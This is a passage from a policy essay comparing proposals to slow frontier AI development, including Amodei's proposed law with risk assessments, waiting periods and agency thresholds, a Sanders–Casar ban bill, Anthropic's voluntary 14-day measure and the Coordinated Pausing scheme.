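Amodei's November essay comes closest to naming a respondent. He wants Congress to require frontier companies to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next generation. An agency would set capability thresholds that a company couldn't pass without matching safety measures, though Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay doesn't suggest values for them.

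The table compares this with the other appeals.

| Appeal | Who would have to act | Standard | Power to change the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employees' letter, July | The US government | None yet | None until somebody develops the tools |
| Amodei's first step, September | Each company | Its own safety practices and commitments | Evaluators can report problems |
| Amodei's proposed law, November | Frontier companies, under an agency | Safety to match capability, with no numbers yet | The agency could block training or release |
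| A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Congress first, then developers | No AI too powerful for people to control | A permanent ban |

Casar responded to Amodei that blog posts are nice but laws are better, Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports. The ban has the simplest standard in the table, although somebody would still have to decide in advance which systems people could control. Amodei opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. The company would currently be the only judge of that, and thezvi sees no explanation of how it would find out.

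Anthropic has voluntarily started to follow parts of the proposal. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to impose. Diario TI reports that he presents the company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Critics can object if Anthropic abandons the measures, but they can't force it to continue them.

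An older proposal, Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing*, was more definite about what event should trigger a slowdown and who should respond. A developer whose model failed a set of tests for dangerous capabilities would pause certain research, and the other developers would hear about the failure and pause too. The hard part is writing the tests, since the companies have an interest in tests that are easy to pass. Thezvi has a similar worry about Amodei's risk assessments, and doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game.

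These proposals would do little for a member of the public unless she could invoke them herself. If Congress set thresholds and let affected people go to court when the agency ignored a breach, she would be in roughly the position of Dieter Janecek, who could demand a plan for Munich's air without proving whose car had polluted it. If only the agency could act, she would have to hope that it did, and the companies it regulates would have much more money and expertise than she does.

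Congress would also face a problem like the government's in Capital Flight, because if it slows American companies down, AI development may move ahead somewhere else. Amodei addresses this risk by pairing his proposals with restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. He also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and thezvi thinks the lead is even larger. If they are right, the threat of losing the race is weaker than it sounds, and Congress can pass a law now that it might not dare to pass once the lead is gone.
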